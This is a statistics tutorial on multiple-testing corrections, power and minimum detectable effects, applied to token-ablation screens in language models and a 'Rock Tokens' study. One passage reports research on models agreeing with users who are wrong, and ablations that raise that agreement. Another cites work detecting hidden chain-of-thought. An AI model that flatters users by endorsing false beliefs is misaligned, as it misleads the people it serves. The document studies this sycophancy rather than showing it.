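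The correlation between tests makes the Rock Tokens p-values somewhat more convincing, though. In a screen of useless tokens, the chance that the smallest p-value is 0.0038 or less falls from 53% with independent tests to about 21% with correlated ones. For 0.0016, it falls from 27% to about 11%. These chances fall because correlated false findings tend to occur together, so more screens have none. Even 11%, however, is well above the usual 5%.

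### Permuting the largest effect

Dunnett's test requires a formula for the correlation. A max-statistic permutation test takes the correlation from the data instead. Suppose the researcher has one answer to each problem without a mask and one with each of the 200 masks:

1. For each problem, shuffle the 201 results at random among the 201 conditions.
2. Recalculate all 200 accuracy changes from the shuffled results, and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
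3. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
4. Find the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed. A token is significant if its real accuracy change is larger than this.

If no mask has an effect and the model samples independently, the 201 results for a problem are 201 attempts by the same model, so their labels are interchangeable. Shuffling the labels then shows how large the largest of the 200 changes tends to be by chance. Each shuffle also produces a new shared baseline, so the shuffled changes are correlated in the same way as the real ones.

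When some tokens do have effects, the researcher can remove the significant ones and repeat the procedure on the rest, much as in Holm's method. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that such stepwise procedures have strong control if each step has at least a limited form of weak control and rejections at one step do not make it harder to reject the remaining hypotheses.

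The test needs the result for every problem under every mask, so a reader who has only the 200 p-values cannot run it. Bonferroni and Holm are easier to apply to published work.

### Seven and three findings where chance predicts ten

The seven findings on MATH-500 and three on IFEval are fewer than the ten that chance alone should produce on each benchmark. We should check whether ten is the right number to expect before interpreting the shortfall.

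An effect-size filter can lower the number of false findings, but the minimum change of 0.01 in the Rock Tokens study makes little difference because it is only about one standard error. A change must be about two standard errors to be significant, so nearly every change that passes the test also passes the filter. The filter would matter if many more runs per problem reduced the standard error to, say, 0.004. A change of 0.01 would then be 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a larger change about 1.2% of the time, so we would expect only about 2.5 false findings.

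A conservative test also lowers the expected number of false findings. McNemar's exact test can give only certain p-values. With ten discordant problems, a split of nine to one gives 0.021, and the next possible split, eight to two, gives 0.109. A test at the 0.05 level therefore gives a false finding only 2.1% of the time, and 200 such tests would produce about 4.3 on average. With five or fewer discordant problems, the test cannot reach 0.05. Jiang and colleagues used a bootstrap, whose true error rate could be somewhat above or below 5%.

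The shared baseline leaves the expected number at ten but makes low counts much more common. We calculate that about 0.9% of screens of useless tokens would have three findings or fewer if the tests were independent, compared with about 48% if they had a correlation of 1/2. A baseline close to its true value produces few false findings, while an unlucky one can produce dozens, which keeps the average at ten. Three findings on IFEval are therefore ordinary for a screen in which no token matters.

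### Which tests belong in the family

The Bonferroni threshold depends on the number of tests, so the researcher must decide which ones to count. Jiang and colleagues treated the 200 tests on each benchmark, MATH-500 and IFEval, as a separate family. This limits the risk of any false finding to 5% on each benchmark, but the risk of at least one false finding across both can be almost 10%. Separate families make sense if the paper makes separate claims about mathematics and following instructions. If the claim is that some tokens are pillars on at least one benchmark, the family has 400 tests and the threshold is 0.000125.

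The extra tests, which masked a candidate together with others in the surrounding window of text, count too. If every token had both tests on both benchmarks, there were up to 800 tests, and correcting across the whole study would set the threshold for each test at 0.0000625. Many of the windows may overlap, which would make their results correlated, but the Bonferroni correction remains valid.

The family also includes tokens that a researcher tested and then dropped because of their results. Someone who masks 500 tokens and writes about the 200 most interesting ones has still run 500 tests. If she excludes 300 tokens before masking them, for instance because they are too rare, she has run only 200. Jiang and colleagues ranked their candidates by training loss before testing them, so they don't need to count the thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary.

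Shrinking the family afterwards to the 100 highest-ranking tokens would raise the threshold to 0.0005, but "certain" and "-like" would still fail. Jiang and colleagues consider those 100 the more stable half of the list, and six of the ten pillars are among them, including these two. By our calculation, "-like" could pass only in a family of at most 31 tests, and "certain" only in a family of at most 13.

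In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) group their tests by the claims they support. They gave models an ordinary prompt and measured whether the models behaved more as they do when told to reason step by step or when told to answer directly. The 16 primary results cover two models, four sets of questions and two software systems. Seven were significant before correction and six after Holm's procedure. The result that lost significance, with its p-value rising from 0.046 to 0.461, came from single-step arithmetic, a negative control. Singh and colleagues expected a score near zero on this task because it needs no extended reasoning.

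They put 24 further tests in a separate family. In these tests, they rechecked an earlier claim by repeating the analysis of the arithmetic word problems with one measurement left out at a time, and all 24 results remained significant after correction. They also recalculated the score with each of the 63 possible combinations of measurements. On the word problems, 84.1% to 90.5% of the combinations were significant before correction, depending on the model and software, and 65.1% to 84.1% were significant after it.

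Grouping by claim is sensible, but including the negative controls in the primary family makes that family larger, so every test in it is less likely to reach significance. This works against the researchers on the claims they hope to support, but in their favor on the controls, where they hope to find no effect. Including the controls did not change the result here, because we calculate that the p-value of 0.046 would have risen to 0.37 even if the eight controls had formed their own family. Singh and colleagues also warn that a control effect that is not significant after correction has not been shown to be zero.

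A researcher can nearly always find a defensible family of tests in which the token she favours passes, so she should choose the family before she sees the results.

### What 10,000 resamples can resolve

Small thresholds are hard to test by resampling. If a token's p-value would be exactly 0.00025 with unlimited resampling, on average only 2.5 of the 10,000 bootstrap resamples in the Rock Tokens study will be at least as extreme as the real result. That count has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so rerunning the analysis with a different random seed could easily change the verdict. With a million resamples, the expected count would be 250 with a standard deviation of about 16, which is precise enough for most purposes.

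A common mistake is to estimate the p-value as b/m when b of m resamples are at least as extreme as the real result. If b is zero, the estimate is also zero, which passes any correction. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give an example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations for each, where about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even if none has an effect. For 200 independent tests of useless tokens with 1,000 permutations each, we calculate an 18% chance of at least one zero, and so of at least one false finding that no correction can remove.

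Phipson and Smyth recommend adding one to both numbers:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, the real result is one more draw from the same distribution as the m simulated ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that b or fewer simulated results match or exceed it is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact when the permutations all differ from one another and from the original data. If repeats are possible, Phipson and Smyth show that the formula gives a slightly too large p-value, which is safer than one that is too small.

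With 10,000 resamples, a token passes the Bonferroni threshold under this rule only if b is 0 or 1. A token whose true p-value is exactly 0.00025 has about a 29% chance of passing, and one with a true p-value of 0.0001 has about a 26% chance of failing. With fewer than 3,999 resamples, no token can pass, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/(m + 1), is above the threshold.

The more tests a study corrects for, the more random comparisons each test needs. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), which removes directions from a model's internal activity rather than tokens from its vocabulary, compares each removed direction with 500 random ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. This is below 0.05/8 = 0.00625, the strictest threshold in Holm's procedure for the study's eight primary tests, and all eight passed. With 200 tests, the strictest threshold would be 0.05/200 =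 0.00025, so 500 comparisons per test could not have produced a finding.

The add-one rule does not make a bootstrap exact, because a bootstrap approximates the null distribution from the observed problems, and the approximation can be poor for very rare results. A permutation test draws from the true null distribution. When there is one answer per problem, McNemar's exact test avoids resampling. These differences do not affect the Rock Tokens verdict, because a p-value of 0.0016 corresponds to about 16 resamples in 10,000, far more than the one that the threshold allows.

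### Is Bonferroni too strict for exploration?

Many researchers think the Bonferroni correction is unsuitable for a search. Someone who screens 200 tokens is looking for candidates to test further, and missing a real pillar may be worse for her than retesting a few useless tokens. The correction also seems to put broader searches at a disadvantage. When Jiang and colleagues widened their list from 100 tokens to 200, they halved the threshold for every token already on it.

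In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper on confidence intervals for experiments that alter a model's internal workings, Asiaee (2026) notes that uncorrected intervals are too optimistic when a researcher scans many components and picks the best-looking one. Asiaee describes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of components, as a simple remedy, and recommends reporting the uncorrected estimates alongside the corrected intervals. But Asiaee also calls Bonferroni "most lossy" in scans of individual components, and hopes to replace it there with control of the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings.

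The objection is right about the search itself, since a researcher can rank her tokens and decide which ten to test again without any correction. But she does need a correction if she cites the screen as evidence that a particular token matters. A reader of that claim wants to know how often a search of this size would turn up such a token by chance. For the token "certain", it would happen roughly between a fifth and a half of the time.

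Lengthening an already long list of tokens also raises the required effect less than the change in the significance threshold suggests. A single two-sided test requires an effect of about 1.96 standard errors. Bonferroni requires 3.48 for 100 tokens and 3.66 for 200, so doubling the list raises the required effect by only about 5%. But an effect must still be nearly twice as large to pass in a screen of 200 as in a single test, and on a benchmark of 500 problems this can cause the screen to miss many real effects. If a researcher can tolerate a few false findings among many true ones, controlling the false discovery rate will often let her keep more of the true ones.

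## Benjamini-Hochberg correction and the share of false findings

Suppose a screen produces 20 findings, 19 real and one false. Under the family-wise error rate, this screen is as much a failure as one with 20 false findings, because the rate depends only on whether any finding is false. But the screen is a good result for a researcher who wants candidates to retest, since only 5% of them are false.

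Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling this share instead. If R is the number of findings and V is the number of false ones, the false discovery rate is

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)].

The false discovery rate is the average share of false findings over many repetitions of the same screen, where a screen without findings counts as zero. One use Benjamini and Hochberg had in mind was the search for chemicals that might become drugs. Researchers want as many candidates as possible from such a search, but too many false leads would burden the confirmatory phase that follows.

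If no token has an effect, every finding is false. The share of false findings is then 100% whenever there is at least one finding, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of any finding, which is the family-wise error rate. When some tokens do have effects, the false discovery rate is lower than the family-wise error rate. A method that controls the family-wise error rate therefore also controls the false discovery rate, but the reverse does not hold.

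### How the procedure works

The researcher chooses the false discovery rate q that she is willing to accept, then takes three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, p(1) to p(m).
2. Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ kq/m.
3. Count the tokens with the k smallest p-values as findings. If no k meets the condition, there are none.

Here is the procedure for ten invented p-values with q = 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is again 0.005.

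| Rank k | p-value | Threshold kq/m | Adjusted p-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.040 | significant | significant |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.043 | no | significant |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.043 | no | significant |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.045 | no | significant |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.048 | no | significant |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.030 | 0.350 | no | no |
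| 7 | 0.350 | 0.035 | 0.500 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.480 | 0.040 | 0.600 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.660 | 0.045 | 0.733 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.900 | no | no |

The largest p-value that meets its threshold is the fifth, so there are five findings. The second p-value is above its threshold but still counts because the fifth meets its threshold. Bonferroni correction and Holm's procedure each give one finding. To get the adjusted p-values, the researcher multiplies the k-th smallest p-value by m/k, then lowers any result that is higher than a later one to the smallest later result.

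Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, even the smallest p-value can miss its threshold and still count as a finding, if a larger p-value meets its own threshold. Suppose that, in ten tests at the 0.05 level, the two smallest p-values are 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest are large. The smallest is above its threshold of 0.005, so Bonferroni and Holm yield no findings. But the second is below its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.010, so both count as findings under that procedure.

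The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of false findings. If the researcher accepts every token with a p-value of t or less, she should expect at most mt false findings. If k tokens qualify, the estimated false share is mt/k. The rule in step 2 sets t to p(k) and requires this estimate to be at most q. In the table, the estimate is 10 × 0.024/5, or 4.8%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure gives the longest list for which this estimate is no higher than q.

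The estimate alone proves nothing, because the researcher chooses the cutoff after seeing the p-values. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure works for independent tests, and Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, later found a shorter argument. Take one useless token, and let k be the number of findings there would be if its p-value were zero. This number depends only on the other tokens. The useless token becomes a finding exactly when its p-value is at most kq/m, which happens with probability kq/m. It then makes up 1/k of the list. Its expected contribution to the false share is therefore

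(kq/m) × (1/k) = q/m,

whatever k is. With m₀ useless tokens, the false discovery rate is m₀q/m, which is at most q. For tests such as McNemar's, which can give only certain p-values, it may be lower.

When some effects are real, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not limit the chance of at least one false finding. Suppose 100 of 200 tokens have effects so strong that the screen always finds them, and the other 100 have no effect. With q = 0.05, the p-value cutoff is at least 100 × 0.05/200 = 0.025. We calculate that this screen has at least a 92% chance of one or more false findings, although its false discovery rate is 2.5%.

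In exchange, the researcher misses fewer real effects. Benjamini and Hochberg simulated 32 tests of real effects that ranged from 1.25 to 5 standard errors. Bonferroni correction detected 42% of them, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure detected 65%.

### Each verdict depends on the other tokens

Whether a token passes Bonferroni correction depends only on its own p-value and the number of tests, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also takes the other tokens' p-values into account. Benjamini and Hochberg's own example is a trial of two heart attack treatments, with 15 comparisons of patient outcomes. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, the last for a reduction in deaths. That result fails Bonferroni correction, which requires 0.0033, but passes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 0.05, where the threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.0133. If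 the first three results, which concerned allergic reactions and bleeding, had been unremarkable, the reduction in deaths would not have passed, even though the evidence for it would have been the same.

This dependence is reasonable if the aim is a list with a small share of errors, since three solid findings leave room for a doubtful fourth. But it also lets a researcher cheat by screening extra tokens that are certain to matter, since each one raises the threshold for the tokens she cares about.

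An honest choice of family often matters less for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure than for Bonferroni correction. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a study of childhood lead exposure that compared two groups of children on 35 measures in three categories. A method that controls the family-wise error rate at 0.05 found six significant differences when applied to each category separately, but only two when applied to all 35 measures together. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found nine either way. Controlling the false discovery rate within each family generally controls it across all the families if they are large and each contains some real effects. A researcher who screens tokens on two benchmarks cannot assume that the tests on each benchmark include real effects.

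### The Rock Tokens result

Jiang and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to their 200 tokens on each benchmark and report no findings at q = 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. They reason that the smallest p-value, 0.0016, is above the first threshold at q = 0.20, which is 0.20/200 = 0.001. That comparison would be enough to rule out findings under Bonferroni or Holm, but not under Benjamini-Hochberg, because a larger p-value can still meet its own threshold, and the smallest would then count as a finding too.

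The smallest p-value does set a minimum length for the list. On MATH-500 it is 0.0038, so every p-value is at least that high, and no rank can pass until its threshold reaches 0.0038. At q = 0.20 the thresholds rise in steps of 0.001, so there must be at least four findings or none. We calculated this minimum for each case:

| Benchmark | Smallest p-value | Minimum at q = 0.05 | Minimum at q = 0.10 | Minimum at q = 0.20 | Strong Pillars |
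|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.0038 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| IFEval | 0.0016 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

At q = 0.05 and 0.10, the minimum is higher than the number of Strong Pillars, the tokens with p-values below 0.05 and an accuracy drop of at least 0.01. A finding would require very low p-values among tokens whose ablation changed accuracy by less than 0.01, which is only about one standard error, so those two results are almost certainly right.

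At q = 0.20, whether "-like" and "certain" count as findings depends on p-values that Jiang and colleagues do not report. They give only the smallest p-value for each benchmark. On IFEval, "-like" would be a finding if the second-smallest p-value were at most 0.002 or the third at most 0.003. On MATH-500, "certain" would be a finding if the fourth were at most 0.004, the fifth at most 0.005, the sixth at most 0.006 or the seventh at most 0.007. Jiang and colleagues may well have used software that checks every rank, in which case their result is correct and only their explanation is incomplete. Readers could have checked the result if the paper had included all ten p-values.

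All ten digits are among the 100 highest-ranking Rock Tokens, so they were in the screen, yet none is a pillar on MATH-500. A model that cannot write "2" cannot write 12 or 25 in figures, so masking that token should lower accuracy by far more than one percentage point. The mask or the list of candidates may not have been quite as described. If the digits had all produced p-values near zero, "certain" would have ranked eleventh and passed at q = 0.10, where the eleventh threshold is 0.0055.

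### Correlated tests

The proof above assumes that a useless token's p-value is independent of the others, but the tests in a token screen share a baseline. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the guarantee still holds under one kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher test statistic for a useless token must never make high statistics for the other tokens less likely. For one-sided tests with normal errors, this condition holds if no useless token's statistic is negatively correlated with any other token's.

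One-sided comparisons with a single control meet this condition, and Benjamini and Yekutieli list them among their applications. A shared baseline therefore does not invalidate the procedure if a researcher tests only whether masks lower accuracy. To also find masks that raise accuracy, she needs two-sided tests, and the guarantee no longer applies.

An inaccurate baseline shifts the measured effect of masking every token, including useless ones. If the baseline is too high by chance, every mask looks more harmful than it is, so useless tokens can be mistaken for useful ones. If it is too low, every mask looks less harmful, and a one-sided test for harm will produce fewer false findings. In a two-sided test, a low baseline also causes false findings, because masking useless tokens seems to improve performance. It also hides tokens that really do help, and detecting those would have lowered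 the share of false findings.

For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controlled the false discovery rate for two-sided normal tests with any correlations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro found. In it, 96% of the tests have no effect, and all the tests share one source of error, as they do in a token screen. The false discovery rate is above 0.0104 when the target rate q is 0.01.

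That excess is tiny, but *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs worse cases. The false discovery rate can reach at least 0.063 when q is 0.05, 0.121 when q is 0.10 and 0.231 when q is 0.20, even if every correlation is positive. As q approaches zero, the ratio of the true rate to q grows without limit, though very slowly. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves an upper bound proportional to q log(1/q), so a researcher can always bring the rate down to the intended level by choosing a low enough q.

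These are worst cases, and a token screen need not resemble them. In Dobriban's example, most of the real effects depend more than twice as strongly on the shared error as the tests with no real effect do. In a token screen with equal numbers of runs, an error in the shared baseline shifts every token's accuracy change by the same amount. We would therefore not worry much about a two-sided screen at q = 0.20, where even Lei's construction adds only about three percentage points. A researcher who wants a guarantee could use the method in *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (Ghosh and Sarkar, 2025), which adjusts the p-values for the correlations between tests. She can work out those correlations from the number of runs.

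For tests with any dependence at all, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that it is enough to divide q by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

This is the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. For 200 tests the sum is about 5.88, so q = 0.05 becomes 0.0085. The first threshold falls to 0.0000425, below Bonferroni's 0.00025, and the thresholds exceed Bonferroni's only from the sixth rank on. If the procedure yields five or fewer findings, Bonferroni correction would yield them all too. It is therefore a poor choice for a screen in which few tokens are likely to matter. On the Rock Tokens data at q = 0.20, it could not yield any findings unless it yielded at least 10 on IFEval or 23 on MATH-500, so it almost certainly yields none.

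### Filtering the findings afterwards

A significant effect may be too small to matter, so researchers often keep only significant findings with large effects. Biologists do this with a volcano plot, which shows each gene's p-value against the size of its change. According to *A benchmark for statistical microarray data analysis*, the interesting results typically lie in the upper corners, where both the p-value and the change pass the usual thresholds.

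Discarding small effects after applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can raise the false discovery rate of the remaining findings well above q. Suppose a screen of 200 tokens at q = 0.05 gives 40 findings, 38 real and two false. Thirty of the real findings are drops of 0.015, measured with a standard error of 0.003, and the other eight are drops of 0.05. The two false findings come from tokens with a standard error of 0.012, so chance had to produce drops of about 0.03 for them to be significant. If the researcher then discards every effect smaller than 0.02, eight real findings and both false ones remain, and the false share rises from 5% to 20%.

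False findings survive such a filter because, among useless tokens, those with the noisiest measurements show the largest effects. In a screen with shared random numbers, standard errors can differ greatly between tokens because masking a common token changes many more answers than masking a rare one.

Equal standard errors reduce the problem but do not remove it. The largest effects then have the smallest p-values, so the filter removes the findings with the largest p-values. In the example with p-values of 0.006 and 0.009, dropping the second leaves one finding with an estimated false share of 10 × 0.006/1, or 6%, which is above q. The guarantee applies to the complete list, not to the part the researcher keeps, whether she filters by effect size, drops the findings that make no sense to her, or writes only about the three most interesting.

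She can avoid this by putting the minimum effect into the null hypothesis. She tests whether the mask lowers accuracy by more than 0.01, rather than whether it lowers accuracy at all, and applies the procedure to those p-values. Suppose the measured drop is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.012. The one-sided p-value is 0.006 when testing for any drop, but 0.048 when testing for a drop of more than 0.01. The second test is much harder to pass, but every token that passes has evidence of an effect large enough to interest her.

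She can also remove tokens before the screen for reasons that don't depend on its results, such as appearing in too few normal answers for a mask to lower accuracy by 0.01.

Jiang and colleagues combined their minimum change of 0.01 with the uncorrected test. No token survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, so this 0.01 filter could not distort the share of false findings among the corrected results.

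### One token from a list with a 20% rate

Suppose a screen of 200 tokens at q = 0.20 gives 20 findings, and one of them is "therefore". The false discovery rate is an average over the list, and findings near the cutoff are much less reliable than those at the top, so "therefore" does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being a real pillar.

The cutoff in this screen is 20 × 0.20/200 = 0.02. If 180 of the tokens are useless, about 3.6 of them should have p-values below 0.02, with half of these between 0.01 and 0.02. Suppose only three of the 20 findings have p-values in that upper range. About 1.8 of these three are likely to be false, or 60%, compared with about 11% of the other 17. The finding for "therefore" is thus much less reliable if its p-value is in the upper range.

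The false discovery rate is also an average over repeated screens, so the share of false findings in any one screen may be very different. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example, in which every null hypothesis is true and all the tests in a screen produce the same p-value. The false discovery rate is exactly q, but whenever one hypothesis is wrongly rejected, so are all the others. A shared baseline causes a milder form of this effect. Lin and Lee (2015), in *Importance of presenting the variability of the false discovery rate control*, found high variability in typical genomic studies and advise researchers to report standard errors for their false discovery rates.

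The Benjamini-Hochberg correction controls the average share of false findings across all screens, counting those that find nothing as 0%. If 100 researchers use q = 0.20 and independent tests to each screen 200 tokens that have no effect, about 80 researchers will have no findings and about 20 will have only false findings. The average false share is 20%, which matches q. But if only the researchers with findings publish, every published finding is false. Benjamini and Hochberg recognised that no procedure can control the false share among screens with at least one finding, because that share is always 100% when no token has an effect.

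A very short list of findings is therefore especially suspect. If the procedure gives a single finding at q = 0.20, that finding's p-value must be at most 0.20/200 = 0.001, which is the Bonferroni threshold for a 20% family-wise error rate. If the p-value of "-like" had been 0.0009 instead of 0.0016, the token would have passed, but up to one in five screens of only useless tokens would also have produced a finding.

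A 20% false discovery rate justifies a decision about the whole list. If retesting a token takes little effort, a researcher can reasonably retest all 20 and expect most of the findings to be real.

### A study where most results survive

Some ablation effects are large enough that the correction hardly matters. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied why language models agree with users who are wrong. Pandey ablated attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, choosing those most active both when a model judged a false statement and when a user pressed it to agree with one. Silencing 13 of these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts hardly changed.

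Pandey tested three kinds of intervention on six models and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 18 results. Fourteen remained significant at q = 0.05, most with adjusted p-values below one in a million. We worked backwards from the adjusted values and found that 12 would also have passed Bonferroni correction.

Two of the four failures came from Qwen3-8B, which agreed with the user every time, with or without the intervention. Another came from Llama-3.1-70B, where the intervention replaced the outputs of only 57 of 5,120 heads with their averages. Pandey suggests that other heads made up for the loss. The last came from the same intervention on Llama-3.3-70B. Pandey argues that this model's initial agreement rate of 3.5% left little room for change, which is less convincing because a different intervention raised that rate by 27 percentage points.

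Pandey's 18 tests also differ from a token screen because they checked a few sets of heads that Pandey already had reason to think important, instead of searching through hundreds of candidates. The size of the effects matters even more. An increase of 53 percentage points would remain significant after any correction in this report with a few hundred questions, whereas the Rock Tokens study looked for changes as small as one point on a benchmark of 500 problems.

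## What small benchmarks can and cannot detect

If masking a token lowers accuracy by one percentage point, a screen on 500 problems will usually miss the effect. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Power depends on the effect size, the number of problems, the noise in each comparison and the significance threshold, and a researcher can calculate it before masking any tokens.

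### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. At the 0.05 level, a measured change is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of 1.96 standard errors would be significant about half the time, because chance puts the measured change below the true effect as often as above it. To be significant 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

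For a paired comparison on N problems, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the minimum detectable effect as

MDE = (z_α + z_power) × σ / √N.

Here z_α is the number of standard errors that significance requires, z_power is 0.84 for 80% power, and σ is the standard deviation of the differences between the two conditions on single problems. Solving for N gives the number of problems needed to detect an effect of size δ:

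N = ((z_α + z_power) × σ / δ)².

If the model answers each problem once in each condition, every difference is −1, 0 or +1. Then σ² equals D − δ², where D is the share of discordant problems. The δ² term is usually small enough to ignore.

Suppose 10% of 500 problems are discordant. Then σ is √0.10 = 0.316, and the standard error is 0.316/√500 = 0.0141, or 1.41 percentage points. A single test at the 0.05 level can detect an effect of 2.80 × 1.41 = 4.0 points. Bonferroni correction for 200 tokens lowers the threshold to 0.00025, which requires 3.66 standard errors and raises the minimum detectable effect to (3.66 + 0.84) × 1.41 = 6.4 points. Detecting a 4.0-point effect with the corrected test would require (4.50/2.80)², or about 2.6, times as many problems.

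The Rock Tokens study set its threshold at one percentage point. If 10% of problems are discordant, we calculate that detecting a one-point effect with 80% power would take about 7,850 problems for a single test and about 20,300 after correction for 200 tokens.

What a small benchmark can detect also depends on how the model samples. The table gives our estimates, in percentage points, for 500 problems like those in MATH-500. Except in the second row, the estimates start from Wang's rule for the total noise at 75% accuracy.

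| Answers per problem in each condition | Standard error | Detectable at 0.05 | Detectable at 0.00025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, sampled independently | 1.9 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| One, with 10% of problems discordant | 1.4 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Five, if question noise is 20% of single-answer variance | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Five, if there is no question noise | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

Jiang and colleagues say they were looking for effects of about 2%. If their standard error was 1.2 points, a token with a true effect of two points had about a 40% chance of reaching p < 0.05 and less than a 3% chance of reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025. If ten of the 200 tokens were real pillars of this size and the tests were independent, more than three-quarters of such screens would still find none of them after correction. So the fact that no token survived correction is very weak evidence against pillars of this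 size.

Smaller benchmarks are much worse at detecting small effects. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle authorization, has 45 paired scenarios per comparison. Its minimum detectable effect is about 18.5 points if ten scenarios are discordant and 42.4 points if all 45 are.

### How well the formula works on real benchmarks

The formula assumes that errors are roughly normal. Kotawala checked this by simulating pairs of models on 500 questions with five tests: McNemar's chi-squared test, its continuity-corrected version, the exact test, the mid-p test and the paired bootstrap. When the models were equally good, every test's false positive rate was within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. Kotawala then simulated a difference that, by the formula, should be significant 80% of the time. The median power was 79% for the chi-squared, mid-p and bootstrap tests, and 76%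 for the continuity-corrected and exact tests, which are conservative. In the least favourable simulation, the exact test's power was about ten percentage points from 80%.

These simulations used the 0.05 level. A normal approximation or a bootstrap is less reliable at 0.00025, because a test at that level depends on much rarer outcomes.

Kotawala also applied the formula to 40 pairwise comparisons from a public leaderboard, covering five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. A comparison counted as unresolved if the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Eleven of the 40 were unresolved, including every gap of two points or less. Bonferroni correction for 40 tests roughly doubles the number of questions required, and it raised the number of unresolved comparisons to 14.

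One unresolved pair was Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag. The chi-squared test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test p = 0.054. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power would take 20,255 questions, about twice as many as the benchmark has. Any result that only just reaches p = 0.05 would likewise need about twice as many questions to detect the observed gap with 80% power, since (1.96/2.80)² is about 0.49.

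A researcher using an ordinary power calculator can easily halve the required number of problems by mistake. Several calculators give the sample size for each of two independent groups. Multiplying this by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, leaves out the variance of one of the two conditions. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

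### Why Benjamini-Hochberg gains little here

At q = 0.05, the smallest Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for 200 tokens is 0.00025, the same as Bonferroni's, so the procedure normally has no more power than Bonferroni when only one token has a real effect. If two tokens have real effects, the second threshold, 0.0005, can apply. In the example with 10% of problems discordant, this lowers the minimum detectable effect only from 6.4 points to 6.1.

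Larger gains require many findings. With ten findings, the cutoff is 0.0025 and the minimum detectable effect is about 5.5 points. With 50 findings, the minimum detectable effect drops to about 4.7 points. Even if all seven pillars on MATH-500 were real and made the list, it would be 5.6 points. A researcher who expects pillars to be rare should therefore plan her screen as if she were using Bonferroni correction.

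### At least thirteen problems must change

The smallest two-sided p-value that McNemar's exact test can give with n discordant problems is 2/2ⁿ, which occurs when all n change in the same direction. This minimum is 0.00049 for 12 problems and 0.00024 for 13. At least 13 problems must change to pass the threshold of 0.00025, and if exactly 13 change, they must all change in the same direction.

With correction for multiple testing, at least 13 problems must change, all in the same direction, for a mask's effect to be significant. That is 2.6 points on MATH-500 but 43 points on a set of 30 AIME problems. If the model normally solves fewer than 13 of the 30, no mask can be shown to be harmful. If one problem changes from wrong to right, 17 must change from right to wrong, a net fall of 53 points. Without correction, six changes in one direction are enough, but that is still 20 points on the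 AIME set.

AIME scores vary widely by chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that one question is worth 3.3 points on a set of 30, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between random seeds on small benchmarks. The upper end looks too high, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered problems cannot exceed 9.1 points. Even two averages of five runs each can differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME 2025, according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025).

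The floor is less severe when each score averages several answers. In a permutation test that reverses the signs of the problems' differences, at least 13 problems must still change in the same direction, but each change can be small.

A token that occurs in few answers may be unable to reach significance. With shared random numbers, only problems whose normal answer contains the token can be discordant. If ten normal answers contain it, the p-value cannot be lower than 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. This is above the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.00025, so the token could never cause a false finding, but the correction still counts it as one of the 200 tests.

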